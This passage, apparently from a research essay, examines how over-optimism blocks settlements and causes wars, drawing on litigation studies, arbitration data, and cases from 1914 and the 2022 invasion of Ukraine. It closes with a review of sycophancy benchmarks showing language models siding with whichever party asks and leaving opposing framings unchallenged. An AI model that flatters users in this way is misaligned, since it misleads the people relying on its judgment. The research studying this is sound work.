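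In earlier research, Babcock and colleagues found that warning participants about the bias changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement. Participants who heard the warning expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. A general warning that an AI mediator flatters its users could fail in the same way, with each party discounting its rival's confidence but keeping its own. The listing exercise avoids this problem by making a party produce specific reasons why it might lose.

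The size of the effect is uncertain because the participants were students with little at stake, and the note may have hinted at how the researchers wanted them to behave. The note also combined a warning with the list, but warnings alone failed, which suggests that the list caused most of the effect.

### When an arbitrator must choose one offer

Some American states set the pay of public employees by final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits a final offer and the arbitrator has to choose one of the two. Exactly half of all final offers therefore succeed. *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Bazerman and Farber, 1987) reports that when Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman asked participants in a bargaining experiment how likely the arbitrator was to choose their offer, the average answer was 68%. Two typical negotiators would have had an excess optimism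 of 0.36.

This overconfidence matters more when the offers are further apart. Suppose a union asks for a 12% raise and an employer offers 8%, and each is 68% sure of winning. The union expects a raise of 0.68 × 12 + 0.32 × 8 = 10.72%, and the employer expects 9.28%. These expectations differ by 1.44 percentage points, so the two sides can settle only if avoiding arbitration is worth at least that much to them combined. If the offers were 10% and 11%, the same overconfidence would produce a difference of only 0.36 points.

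*The Chilling Effect Of Optimism* shows in a model that optimistic parties make more extreme final offers, especially if their optimism is naive. In the paper's laboratory experiments, optimistic expectations moved the parties' final positions further apart and made disputes more likely.

Expert help may counteract over-optimism. *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents* covers 18 years of final-offer arbitration over the wages of police officers and firefighters in New Jersey. Parties who hired experts constructed and presented their offers more successfully than parties who acted alone. The experts may have corrected their clients' optimism, but they may also have been better at persuading arbitrators.

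Bazerman and Farber doubted that optimism could fully explain failed negotiations, and they tested this by comparing two kinds of arbitration. Parties settle by themselves less often under conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator can impose any terms, than under final-offer arbitration. If optimism were the main cause of failure and were equally common under both systems, final-offer arbitration should leave more room for a deal between parties who share the same expectations. That room exists because the parties want to avoid the risk of an unfavorable award, and it determines how optimistic they can be and still settle.

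Using earlier estimates of how arbitrators behave, they calculated the opposite. In a middling case, the room for agreement was 1.78 percentage points of wage increase under conventional arbitration and only 0.74 under final-offer arbitration. Yet parties settled less often under conventional arbitration, even though the wider room for agreement should have let them settle despite more optimism.

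The result depends on the parties being equally optimistic under both systems, which is open to question. Bazerman and Farber themselves suggest that final-offer arbitration makes each party think about how its offer will look to others. If that also makes the parties less optimistic, optimism could still explain the difference. They also suggest that parties under conventional arbitration avoid concessions in case the arbitrator later holds these against them. They do not dispute that conflicting expectations are common and can cause disagreement.

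### Lawyers' forecasts

Students playing litigants may be more naive than lawyers with real clients. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked lawyers in 44 American states about a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. The researchers later compared these forecasts with the outcomes of 481 cases.

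The lawyers put their chances of achieving their goal at 64% on average, and 57% achieved it. The errors were larger among lawyers with low or high forecasts. Those who gave themselves at most a 45% chance were too pessimistic. They forecast 27% on average, and 48% succeeded. Those who gave themselves more than a 65% chance were too confident. In civil cases, lawyers whose forecasts exceeded 75% gave an average forecast of 81%, but only 63% succeeded.

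| Lawyers for | Average forecast | Achieved their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiffs | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendants | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecutors | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defendants | 50% | 44% |

In civil cases, most of the overconfidence was on the plaintiffs' side. Adding the two civil forecasts would not accurately measure excess optimism, because the lawyers were not opponents in the same cases and they set their own goals. If those goals are modest, a single settlement can meet both sides' goals.

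Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were about as overconfident as the rest. One reason may be that lawyers don't notice their mistakes, and so have little reason to make more cautious forecasts. When the researchers asked the lawyers afterwards whether they had achieved their minimum goal, 66% said yes, but only 57% had. Two thirds of those who fell short were still somewhat or very pleased with the result.

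Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also tried a version of the listing exercise, asking 212 of the lawyers for reasons why they might fail before asking for a forecast. The average forecast was 64.3% with or without the question, and 18 lawyers could not or would not give a reason. This result seriously challenges the remedy that worked so well on students. The lawyers may have needed a stronger prompt, since many gave only one reason. Another possible explanation is that they had known their cases for some time, whereas the students had only just read the file. The study doesn't settle which explanation is right, and it did not test whether the exercise led to more settlements.

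### Parties who should have taken the offer

Court records allow a more direct check on failed negotiations. In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) examined 2,054 California cases that went to trial or arbitration and in which both sides' last settlement positions were known. They counted a party's rejection of a proposal as an error if the proposal was at least as good for that party as the eventual award. Their results broadly matched those of three earlier studies by Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud and by Jeffrey Rachlinski.

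| Earlier study | Cases | Plaintiffs in error | Defendants in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Syverud, 1985–86 | 529 | 61% | 25% |
| Gross and Syverud, 1990–91 | 359 | 65% | 26% |
| Rachlinski | 656 | 56% | 23% |

In 86% of the cases in Gross and Syverud's first sample, one side would have done at least as well by accepting its opponent's last proposal. In the rest, about one case in seven, the award fell between the two positions.

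In Rachlinski's study, plaintiffs made more errors than defendants, but the average error cost a plaintiff $27,687 and a defendant $354,900. Multiplying these costs by how often each side erred gives about $16,000 per case for plaintiffs and $82,000 for defendants. Rachlinski concluded that going to trial benefited plaintiffs on average, even though most of them would have done better by settling.

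A high rate of error doesn't prove that a party was too optimistic. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning $100,000, a trial would cost it $5,000, and the defendant offers $30,000. The trial is worth $35,000 on average, so refusing is sensible, even though the plaintiff will end up with less than the offer 60% of the time. Defendants' expensive errors may not come from optimism either. Rachlinski attributes them to a willingness to gamble when facing a loss, which can lead a defendant to refuse a good offer even if it judges its chances correctly.

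The sample also leaves out every case that settled, as Kiser and colleagues acknowledge. They found that case type and forum predicted errors better than the lawyer's experience or gender did, which suggests that the errors are not confined to a few bad lawyers.

### Optimism or private information?

In the early 1970s, William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould developed the optimism model to explain why some lawsuits go to trial. In this model, a trial happens when the amount the plaintiff expects to win exceeds the amount the defendant expects to lose by more than their combined legal costs. George Priest and Benjamin Klein added in 1984 that this can happen even if neither side is biased. Each side estimates the strength of the plaintiff's case with some error, and the cases that reach trial are those in which the plaintiff happens to overestimate it and the defendant happens to underestimate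 it.

An invented example shows which cases go to trial. Suppose the plaintiff wins if the defendant's fault exceeds a legal standard, and each side's estimate of the fault has a standard error of one unit. In the first case, the fault is exactly at the standard. The plaintiff overestimates it by half a unit and puts its own chances at 69%, while the defendant underestimates it by half a unit and puts the plaintiff's chances at 31%. In the second case, the fault is two units above the standard, and the same errors lead the plaintiff to put its chances at 99% and the defendant to put them at 93%. The estimates differ by 38 points in the first case and 6 in the second, so with combined costs of 20% of the stakes, only the first goes to trial. Priest and Klein therefore expected most trials to be close cases, with plaintiffs winning about half.

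The rival explanation, which Lucian Bebchuk developed in 1984, is private information. For instance, a defendant may know whether it was careless while the plaintiff does not. The plaintiff then faces a trade-off between risk and return, because a higher demand brings in more if the defendant accepts it but is more likely to be refused. Some plaintiffs gamble on a high demand and end up at trial, even though neither side is biased and each side's forecasts are right on average.

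The injury-case experiments are the clearest evidence that bargaining can fail without private information. Both sides had the same file and knew it, yet without the listing exercise more than a third of pairs failed to settle. More pairs settled when they learned their roles late, although the delay gave neither side any new facts about the accident. These experiments do not show how many real trials result from optimism, because real litigants often know things their opponents do not.

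The lawyers' overconfidence also seems to favor the optimism model, but the sample makes this less certain. The lawyers chose cases they expected to go to trial. If settlement is less likely when both sides overestimate their chances, such cases will contain more overestimates than usual, even if lawyers are unbiased in general. A perfectly rational lawyer would allow for this selection effect, just as Alice should allow for Bob's willingness to play in the dice game.

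Results at trial are harder to interpret. Gross and Syverud found that plaintiffs were more than twice as likely as defendants to have refused a settlement offer better than the trial result, whereas Priest and Klein had expected both sides to make this mistake equally often. The finding counts against the simplest version of Priest and Klein's theory, but not against optimism as a cause of failed settlements, since plaintiffs may be more biased or the two sides may have different amounts at stake.

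Optimism and private information can also work together to prevent settlements. *Asymmetric information, self-serving bias and the pretrial negotiation impasse* (Langlais, 2008) cites evidence that litigants differ mainly in how well they can predict the trial, not in what they know about the defendant's fault. It then models self-serving bias as the source of this difference. In labor disputes, Bazerman and Farber found that neither optimism nor a simple private-information model explained why settlement rates differed between the two kinds of arbitration. The private-information model predicts fewer failures where failure costs more, which is again the opposite of what happened.

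### How much room is there for honest disagreement?

Two lawyers can disagree widely about a case only if the facts leave its outcome uncertain. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) measured how far the court record determines the outcome of a case. They collected 102,721 civil cases from 12 American states and trained a statistical model to predict whether each would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. For each filing, the model used only what was already on the record, including how similar earlier cases had ended.

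The model was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement". When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right at least 95% of the time, but only about one document in twenty received such a forecast. More detailed information about the facts, the judge and the law firms improved the forecasts for fairly clear cases but made almost no difference for the most uncertain ones. Among cases of similar length, forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on.

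In many disputes, then, nothing in the file would show that a moderately optimistic lawyer was wrong. If a well-informed outsider would call a case even, each side's lawyer might honestly put their own client's chances at 60%. With costs of 0.1 each, that difference is enough to eliminate the bargaining range. A mediator could push two parties this far apart without contradicting the record. Flattering a party with a hopeless case would be harder.

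Uncertainty makes disagreement possible but does not cause it, since both sides may think the chances are even. Lera and colleagues found that settlement was most common at low to intermediate uncertainty, where more than half of the documents came from cases that settled, compared with about a quarter for the most predictable cases and a third for the least predictable. They suggest that clear cases often end in default or dismissal, while the parties in very uncertain cases may hold conflicting expectations. They also note that part of the pattern follows from how they measured uncertainty, because settlement was one of the outcomes the model was predicting.

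### How human mediators test expectations

Mediators often deal with over-optimism by asking a party in private what its figure is based on. Mediation Magazine's *Helping Parties Value Cases for Settlement* recommends first asking whether the figure is what the case might be worth at trial or what it is worth to settle today. A plaintiff thinking of a jury's verdict may have left out the delay, the legal fees and the risk that the defendant cannot pay, while a defendant who expects to win may have left out how much it will cost to do so.

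The mediator then breaks the number into parts, such as the chance of proving liability, the damages that the evidence supports and the costs still to come. This can lower an estimate without the mediator having to say that it is too high. Suppose a plaintiff feels 70% sure of winning. When asked about each step, the plaintiff estimates an 80% chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, an 80% chance of then proving fault and an 80% chance of then proving that the fault caused the injury. The plaintiff needs all three to win, and the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The mediator can also ask about outcomes between complete victory and defeat, such as winning on liability but receiving less than expected.

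Mediation Magazine presents this as a way to make parties more realistic, not more pessimistic, and warns that repeating an unsupported number does not make it more persuasive. Its account is based on professional experience and includes no settlement rates. Lawyers seem to value the service. In a survey that Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite, the factor lawyers most often named as helping parties settle was a settlement judge's ability to assess a case objectively. They named it more than twice as often as any other factor.

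The listing experiment is still the closest thing to a measurement of how this kind of questioning affects settlement. Babcock and colleagues proposed adding the exercise to pretrial conferences and court-ordered mediation. Neither side sees the other's list, so a party can be frank without revealing anything to its opponent. The lawyers who dismissed similar questions in a telephone interview or at a seminar might be harder to persuade, but a mediator can press them further by asking how much each weakness should take off their number.

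## Have states gone to war because both sides expected to do well?

Researchers cannot randomly assign presidents to sides in a war, and no judge rules afterward on whether a government should have taken the last offer, so the closest they can get is a simulation. In an experiment that Dominic Johnson and colleagues published in 2006, people played a wargame and predicted where they would rank among the 200 players. Those who made unprovoked attacks had ranked themselves 60th on average, compared with 75th for those who avoided war.

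Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100, so even the peaceful players seem to have rated themselves too highly. The difference between their predictions and the attackers' was smaller than the amount by which both groups apparently overrated themselves. The players who expected to do best tended to do worst.

Unlike the injury-case experiments, which controlled when participants learned their roles, this experiment did not control the players' confidence. A taste for risk, for example, could have produced both the high predictions and the attacks. Men were also more overconfident than women, so anything else that makes men quicker to attack would strengthen the link between confidence and attacks. The experiment compares each player's confidence with that player's own attacks, so it does not quite test mutual optimism, though one optimist may be enough if either side can start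 a war alone.

### Secret allies

The first difficulty in studying real wars is finding out what each side believed. In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub approached this indirectly by studying secret alliances. A state with a secret ally knows it is stronger than it looks to its rival. Once the treaty becomes public, researchers can see which side had reason to underestimate the other, without relying on what leaders said at the time.

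Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* finds that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are stronger than its opponent expects. It concludes that mutual optimism is a significant factor in conflict and a plausible trigger for it.

A hypothetical example shows how a secret ally can prevent a deal. A and B would be evenly matched on their own, but A's ally raises its chance of winning to 0.75. B, unaware of the alliance, still puts its own chance at 0.50, so excess optimism is 0.25. That exceeds the combined war costs of 0.20 (0.10 each), so no deal is possible. If A revealed the alliance, B's estimate would fall to 0.25 and the full bargaining range of 0.20 would return. A may prefer to keep quiet, for much the same reason that China hid its troops in 1950.

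The finding also bears on whether rivals see through their own optimism, since the secret would matter less if B could take A's firmness as a sign of hidden strength. Still, states that expect a war have more reason to look for secret allies, so that expectation could explain some of the link. The mistake in the study also differs from the one a flattering mediator would cause, because A is right about its strength and only B is wrong, whereas two flattered parties could both be wrong.

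### The crises that ended in peace

Leaders' public statements are a poor guide to what they expected. *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs 2020) points out that even a pessimistic leader has reason to predict victory, because doing so helps to preserve the leader's honor and motivate the troops. Doubts tend to appear only in private records. Before the United States intervened in Laos in 1964, President Johnson told his advisers to go ahead but admitted that he had doubts. Governments often release such records only decades later, if at all.

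A second problem would remain even if we had perfect records of every war. Blainey was struck by how optimistic leaders were when wars began, but leaders may be just as optimistic in crises that end peacefully, and historians write fewer books about those. Suppose 20 out of 100 crises lead to war, and both sides expected to do well in 16 of those 20. The table shows two possibilities for the other 80.

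| Peaceful crises in which both sides were optimistic | Chance of war when both were optimistic | Chance of war otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 64 of 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 16 of 80 | 50% | 6% |

Optimism makes no difference to the likelihood of war in the first row, but makes war about eight times as likely in the second. Someone who studied only the wars would find optimism in 80% of them in both cases. Studies of when conflicts start, such as Bas and Schub's, can avoid this problem by including pairs of states that stayed at peace. Case studies can't, but they can show what particular leaders thought and why.

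### Was the optimism of July 1914 mutual?

When Russia ordered general mobilization in July 1914, a step that was certain to set off a European war, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. This looks like a clear case of two sides each expecting to win. Fey and Ramsay argue that such cases should not arise among rational parties, because each side's eagerness should worry the other.

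Debs answers that a country may attack because it has good news about the balance of power, or because it is so resolved that it will fight even though it expects to lose. An opponent who sees only the decision to attack cannot tell which reason led to it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has a 30% chance of having good news about its army and, independently, a 40% chance of being highly resolved. It attacks if either is true, which happens 58% of the time. The chance that an attacker has good news is then 0.30 / 0.58, or about 52%. If good news were the only motive, an attack would prove that the country had it. Because resolve could also explain the attack, an opponent can more easily stay optimistic.

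Debs reads Russia as the resolved party, whose officials arguably lacked confidence that they would win but preferred war anyway. The Germans and the French welcomed their enemies' decision because they thought it justified their own offensive plans. Their celebrations are therefore weaker evidence of confidence than they first appear, because a government that has already decided to attack will welcome an excuse even if it is unsure of winning.

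So the plain statement that both sides expected to do well is doubtful for Russia. The two sides' estimates could still have added up to more than 1, since only one side has to be confident. Resolve also leaves less room for error, because a country that hardly minds the losses has a low cost of fighting. With costs of 0.02 on one side and 0.10 on the other, an excess above 0.12 is enough to remove every deal. (These figures only illustrate the model. Nobody recorded such numbers in 1914.)

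Herwig argues in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately, on grounds of realpolitik. This contradicts the tradition that blames the war on mobilization timetables that got out of control. If he is right, the beliefs of a few dozen people mattered a great deal. Their deliberate choices could still have rested on bad estimates, but Herwig's argument doesn't establish how many of these men were too optimistic.

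### What Russia's leaders expected of Ukraine

In many wars, nobody doubts which army is bigger. Debs lists the Soviet Union against Finland in 1939 and the United States against Japan in 1941 and against Iraq in 1990 and 2003. In each pair, the stronger state had at least three times the material capabilities of the weaker one, and in one pair it had 77 times as much. When the sides disagree in such cases, it is more likely to be about how hard and how long the weaker one will fight.

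Russia had about five times Ukraine's capabilities when it invaded in February 2022. President Putin spoke of his compatriots' "invincible force", and President Zelensky called Ukrainians "indomitable". Wartime leaders' public statements reveal little about their private beliefs, so the invasion plans are better evidence. Euromaidan Press' *Russia had a secret plan to wipe Ukraine off the face of the Earth* (2022) summarizes a study of those plans by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, which drew on captured copies of Russian orders. Russia aimed to subjugate the Ukrainian state, and its special services and a small group of senior officials around Putin did most of the planning.

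One of those services, the FSB, had sponsored a poll of Ukrainians a few weeks before the invasion. Some of the results must have been encouraging, since only 27% of those surveyed trusted the president's office and 28% trusted the police. But 68% trusted the army, and 51% were confident that it could repel an invasion. RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes* adds that Kyiv differed markedly from the east, with high trust in civil society and voluntary groups. In the east, the FSB had little evidence that people would regret losing their politicians.

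A planner who wanted to hear that Ukraine would yield could find support in these figures, and so could one who expected it to fight. Distrust of a president is also weak evidence that people will not resist a foreign army. Most respondents didn't expect an invasion, so their answers were even weaker evidence of what they would do during one.

In RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War*, Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds found that Russia's special services systematically overstated their successes to their superiors and concealed their weaknesses. The Washington Post's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023) reports that Russian spies told their superiors that a network of agents in Ukraine would actively support Moscow if Russia invaded. The attack on Kyiv failed, and two years later the war was at a stalemate.

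This may be the closest human precedent for a mediator that tells a party its rival will give way. In the bargaining model, a government that believes this message raises its estimate of its chance of winning and lowers its estimate of the cost of fighting. Suppose it puts its chance of winning at 0.95 and its cost at 0.05. Its minimum terms are then 0.90. If it expected determined resistance, it might put its chance at 0.50 and its cost at 0.30, and it would settle for anything above 0.20. The rival would refuse the demand for 0.90 if it expected more than 0.10 from fighting, so the bargain could fail even if the rival were not at all optimistic.

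The precedent is imperfect because the spies advised only one side and exaggerated their own achievements, probably to protect their standing, rather than praising Putin's position to please him. Debs also notes that most Western analysts, whom the FSB did not advise, expected a quick Russian victory too. Honest reports about the agent network might have left Putin nearly as confident in his army, but they would at least have removed one reason to expect a short war.

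### Why diplomats sound less certain

Leaders learn about a rival mostly from their staff, but Schub (2025) argues in *Wars of Ignorance* that they consistently silence the advisers who conduct diplomacy. Diplomats study a rival's resolve and the unity of its government, which are harder to observe than the tanks and bases that generals can count and photograph. Without diplomats' advice, Schub argues, leaders overlook the things that are hardest to predict and so become more certain about how a war will go.

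Schub identified 61 occasions on which American presidents from Eisenhower to Carter discussed using force. He collected 5,404 statements from declassified records, made by 176 speakers in meetings with the president or in memos to him. A computer program sorted the text by whether it concerned the rival's military strength or politics. Schub then counted words that express doubt, such as "possibility" and "unpredictable".

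State Department officials talked more about politics than other advisers did. Words of doubt made up 5.6% of their advice, compared with 5.0% for everyone else. The share was 38% higher for diplomats speaking about politics than for defense officials speaking about military matters, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

In 1965, while President Johnson was deciding whether to send troops to the Dominican Republic, defense officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the island. A senior diplomat warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still uncertain.

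The record doesn't support the idea that the diplomats sounded doubtful because they opposed using force. Civilian defense officials took the more aggressive position in 30% of cases and State Department officials did so in 25%, with no substantive difference in the rest. A president who leaves the diplomats out mainly loses information, including the fact that nobody knows the answer.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this account. President Bush had sidelined the State Department, and his officials expected Iraq to be stable soon after Saddam Hussein fell. When Bush watched residents of Basra react to the arriving troops, he reportedly wondered why they weren't cheering. Seven years after American combat troops arrived in Vietnam, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was still surprised by the losses North Vietnam could take.

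Word counts measure what advisers said, not what presidents came to believe, and a hesitant adviser is not always more accurate. The records also come from only one country during the Cold War.

### Can other advisers correct a flattering one?

A government has several sources that can contradict each other, which a party alone with a mediator may lack. In principle this helps a lot. If one of four advisers overstates the chance of winning by 0.20 and the other three are right on average, a leader who weights all four equally will be too optimistic by only 0.05.

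The benefit disappears if the leader listens to whoever is most encouraging. If four honest advisers make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, a leader who always believes the most favorable of them will overestimate the chance of winning by about 0.10 on average. With eight such advisers, the overestimate rises to about 0.14, so more advice makes this leader's estimate worse.

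Real leaders seem to favor some messages over others. Schub reports in *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* that hawkish advisers have more influence because others, especially conservative leaders, defer to them. Advisers who prepare more for meetings also have more influence, but they are different people from the hawks. Experience and social connections make no difference. An adviser can be hawkish without being optimistic, recommending force while expecting a hard fight. But a hawk who is also optimistic will have more influence than a doubtful colleague.

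Russia had rival intelligence agencies in 2022. The BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* reports RUSI's finding that the head of one of them, the foreign intelligence service (SVR), asked Putin to delay the invasion because his service needed more time to prepare. Putin refused. The request seems to have concerned timing, so it may not have challenged the belief that Ukraine would give way. A second agency is a check only if it questions the same claim and the leader is willing to listen.

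Tyler Jost's book on how institutions produce miscalculation describes several governments in which some officials understood the situation better than the leader did. According to *Why Study National Security Institutions?*, Chinese diplomats quietly questioned whether the Soviet threat was as severe as Mao's policy implied, and Pakistani diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate an incursion into Kashmir. In both cases, the government's organization kept these assessments from reaching the leader. Jost sees a trade-off, because arrangements that bring a leader good information can also threaten the leader's political security.

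Governments sometimes go ahead with a policy despite warnings. The United States began its strategic bombing of North Vietnam after repeated wargames had indicated that escalation would not make Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Some leaders also make it too dangerous for advisers to speak candidly. Former members of Saddam's regime said that nobody dared to challenge his account of events before the 2003 war. An adviser who is afraid to disagree has a much stronger reason to agree than any chatbot does.

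The advisers may be overconfident themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) assessed about 2,000 national security officials and found widespread overconfidence, although their agencies have strong incentives to judge uncertainty well. Two minutes of training significantly reduced it. This result is more encouraging than the one for litigants, who applied a warning about bias only to their opponents. But most of these agencies do not systematically collect the data they would need to find and correct such errors, and it is not yet known whether brief training would still help in a real crisis, when a leader is hoping for good news.

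On this evidence, staff and rival agencies can protect a state from one flattering source, but how well they do so depends heavily on the leader. A private litigant or small company that consults an AI mediator has fewer people to ask and can also ignore their advice.

### Wars that accurate beliefs would not prevent

The main rival explanation for many of these wars is the commitment problem that Robert Powell analyzed in 2006, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger. Correcting both sides' beliefs about who would win would not prevent such a war.

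Both main cases could be wars of this kind. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of the Russian army. In 2022, Russian leaders could expect Ukraine to become harder to coerce as it armed itself and moved closer to the West. Evidence that a leader was overconfident does not rule this out, because an overconfident leader can also fear the future.

Some scholars give a related account of wars that strong states start. Debs writes that before 2003 the United States wanted Iraq to cooperate fully with weapons inspectors but could not credibly promise to leave it alone if it did. Libya's experience strengthened doubts about such promises. Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear program after the invasion of Iraq, and in 2011 NATO-backed rebels overthrew and killed him. Kim Jong Un had reason to be wary when John Bolton, the American national security adviser, recommended the "Libya model"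 for North Korea in 2018.

But Debs doubts that unreliable promises are enough to cause war once the sides can bargain. In his model, a weak state that expects its rival to ask for more later demands better terms at the start. The strong state's hope that the weak state will collapse quickly does more to cause war, and that hope depends partly on how well it thinks the weak state can withstand a war.

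Beliefs about the cost and length of a war can matter even when the underlying problem is one of commitment. Suppose that everything two states will ever dispute is worth 10 today, and that the rising state will soon be strong enough to secure at least 4.5 of it, whatever it promises now. Peace is then worth at most 5.5 to the declining state. If fighting now is really worth 7 to the declining state, it will attack even if its advisers tell it the truth. If fighting is really worth only 4, because the rival will resist for years, accurate advice would keep the peace. But an adviser who promised that the rival would quickly collapse could make war seem worth 7 and bring about an attack that the shift in power alone would not have caused.

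## Do AI systems support whichever side is asking?

The bargaining model assumes that the mediator flatters both sides. Researchers can test whether language models encourage both parties to a dispute, but the results depend on which kind of encouragement they look for. A mediator might tell a party "you are in the right", which is a judgment about how people have behaved. It might also say "you would win", which is a forecast of what a court or a war would decide, or "they will give way", which is a forecast of how the rival will respond to a demand.

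Both forecasts enter the model directly. The first raises a party's minimum terms, and the second makes it more willing to gamble on a low offer. Moral support works less directly, since people who are in the right can still lose lawsuits. But a party may assume that a judge will agree with the mediator, or it may refuse terms that it now considers unjust. If accepting an unjust offer feels as bad as losing 0.05 of the prize, the party's minimum terms rise by 0.05, as if it had overrated its chances by that much.

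Most tests of whether language models side with the user measure only whether the model says the user is in the right. One recent test of legal advice comes closer to measuring whether the model says the user would win. None of the tests described here measures whether the model says the other side will give way.

### One conflict, told from each side

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take the side of whoever is asking. They started with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask other users whether they were "the asshole". The consensus on every post was that the writer was not at fault. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the stories in which the other person was clearly in the wrong and rewrote them from that person's point of view, producing 1,591 pairs of opposing accounts. They then gave each post separately to 11 models and asked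 only whether the writer was at fault.

In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten post, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say that. Google's Gemini sided with the daughter both times, while GPT-4o told each of them that she was not at fault.

On average, the models cleared both writers in 48% of pairs. The last two columns of the table come from separate free-form answers, and show how often a model emotionally validated both writers and how often it accepted both writers' framing of the story without questioning it.

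| Model | Cleared both writers | Validated both | Accepted both framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 72% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 56% | 64% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 81% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 56% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 57% | 80% |
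| Mistral Small 24B | 67% | 51% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 80% |

GPT-5 rarely cleared both writers when it had to give a verdict, but it accepted both framings in 81% of pairs when it could write freely. A private session with a mediator is more like the free-form setting, so a model could avoid contradicting itself outright and still leave two incompatible stories unchallenged.

### Would people have done better?

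Cheng and colleagues argue that people would endorse only one side of each conflict, whatever their moral views. The Reddit verdicts support this for the original posts, but the comparison has no human verdicts on the rewritten ones. GPT-4o may have given some wrongdoers a good defense. In one rewritten post, a parent who disrupted the schedule of a child's group project by arriving early for pickup describes the early arrival as careful planning for traffic. Someone who read only that version might have cleared the parent too.

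The published instructions for rewriting the posts also cast doubt on the 48% figure. GPT-4o was supposed to end with the question "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" A model that answered no to both posts would then have cleared the same person twice, which is consistent. In the published examples, the wrongdoers instead ask about their own conduct, so the instructions do not seem to match the data. If some pairs did follow them, the figure is too high.

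The first problem matters less for a mediator that meets the parties privately. Real disputants also tell the story in their own favor, so a mediator that accepts each version will encourage both. But a mediator eventually hears both accounts, while the models in this test received only one at a time.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a design that is closer to mediation, because the model reads both parties' accounts of the same facts. It covers 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, loans and child custody. The researchers change only which party is "me" and which is "them", and the order of the accounts. If the verdict follows the label, the model is favoring the user rather than responding to a better story.

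ELEPHANT does compare models directly with people on other questions. Across 3,027 requests for advice, models offered emotional validation 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the asker's framing 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people. In another 2,000 Reddit posts where the consensus was that the writer was at fault, most models were also much more validating than the human commenters, though Gemini was about as validating as the commenters and questioned the writer's framing more often.

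A mediator can validate both parties without flattering them, though. It can say it understands why they are upset without changing what either expects to get. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for not separating acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim, and scores the two separately over several rounds of conversation. For the same reason, ELEPHANT's verdicts are better evidence than its validation scores that AI systems tell users they are in the right.

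The wording of a prompt can also change results a great deal. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), sycophantic agreement occurred 93% of the time with casual wording, 5% with neutral wording and 2% with an expert framing. A mediator with formal instructions might therefore flatter much less than the same model in a casual chat.

### When the parties are countries

If two governments consulted the same model, it might instead favor one of them, whoever is asking. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open-weight models descriptions of possible war crimes, acts of aggression and other violations of international law. Each description came in two versions that differed only in which country was the aggressor. Another model then scored, from 0 to 15, how unevenly the two answers treated the countries.

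For pairs of countries in conflict or political tension, the models' average scores ranged from 2.87 to 4.96. Every model scored 0.50 to 2.11 points higher on these pairs than on fictional countries and real ones without recent conflicts. For some models, much of the difference came from refusing the task, or rejecting its premise, for only one of the two countries.

A model that consistently preferred one country would shift the terms without narrowing the range of possible deals, like a mediator that flatters one side and discourages the other. A model that leans toward whichever government is asking would do more to prevent agreement. Abboud and colleagues cite research by Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), which found that models tend to align their answers with the user's political background.

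### Building a case on the client's word

The closest evidence on whether AI systems tell people "you would win" comes from *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well 26 models advise a client with a legal problem. For each of 461 published court decisions, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under American law, legal experts wrote one version of the facts as the client believes them, in everyday language, and another as the court found them. The two versions conflict on about two thirds of the facts.

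A simulated client has only its own version of the case. The model under test plays the lawyer and questions the client for up to ten turns, then writes a memo analyzing the case. A panel of other language models compares the conversation and the memo with the court's findings. In a check of 422 items, legal experts agreed with the panel 95.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues look for sycophancy by comparing the share of relevant facts that the lawyer collects with the share that it handles correctly in the memo. Handling facts correctly means correcting or qualifying the client's version where the court did not accept it. A lawyer that scores well on the first measure and badly on the second has accepted the client's story without testing it. The table shows both scores for some of the models, along with issues resolved (the share of necessary legal points that the memo addresses) and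 claims supported (the share of the memo's claims that have a basis in the conversation).

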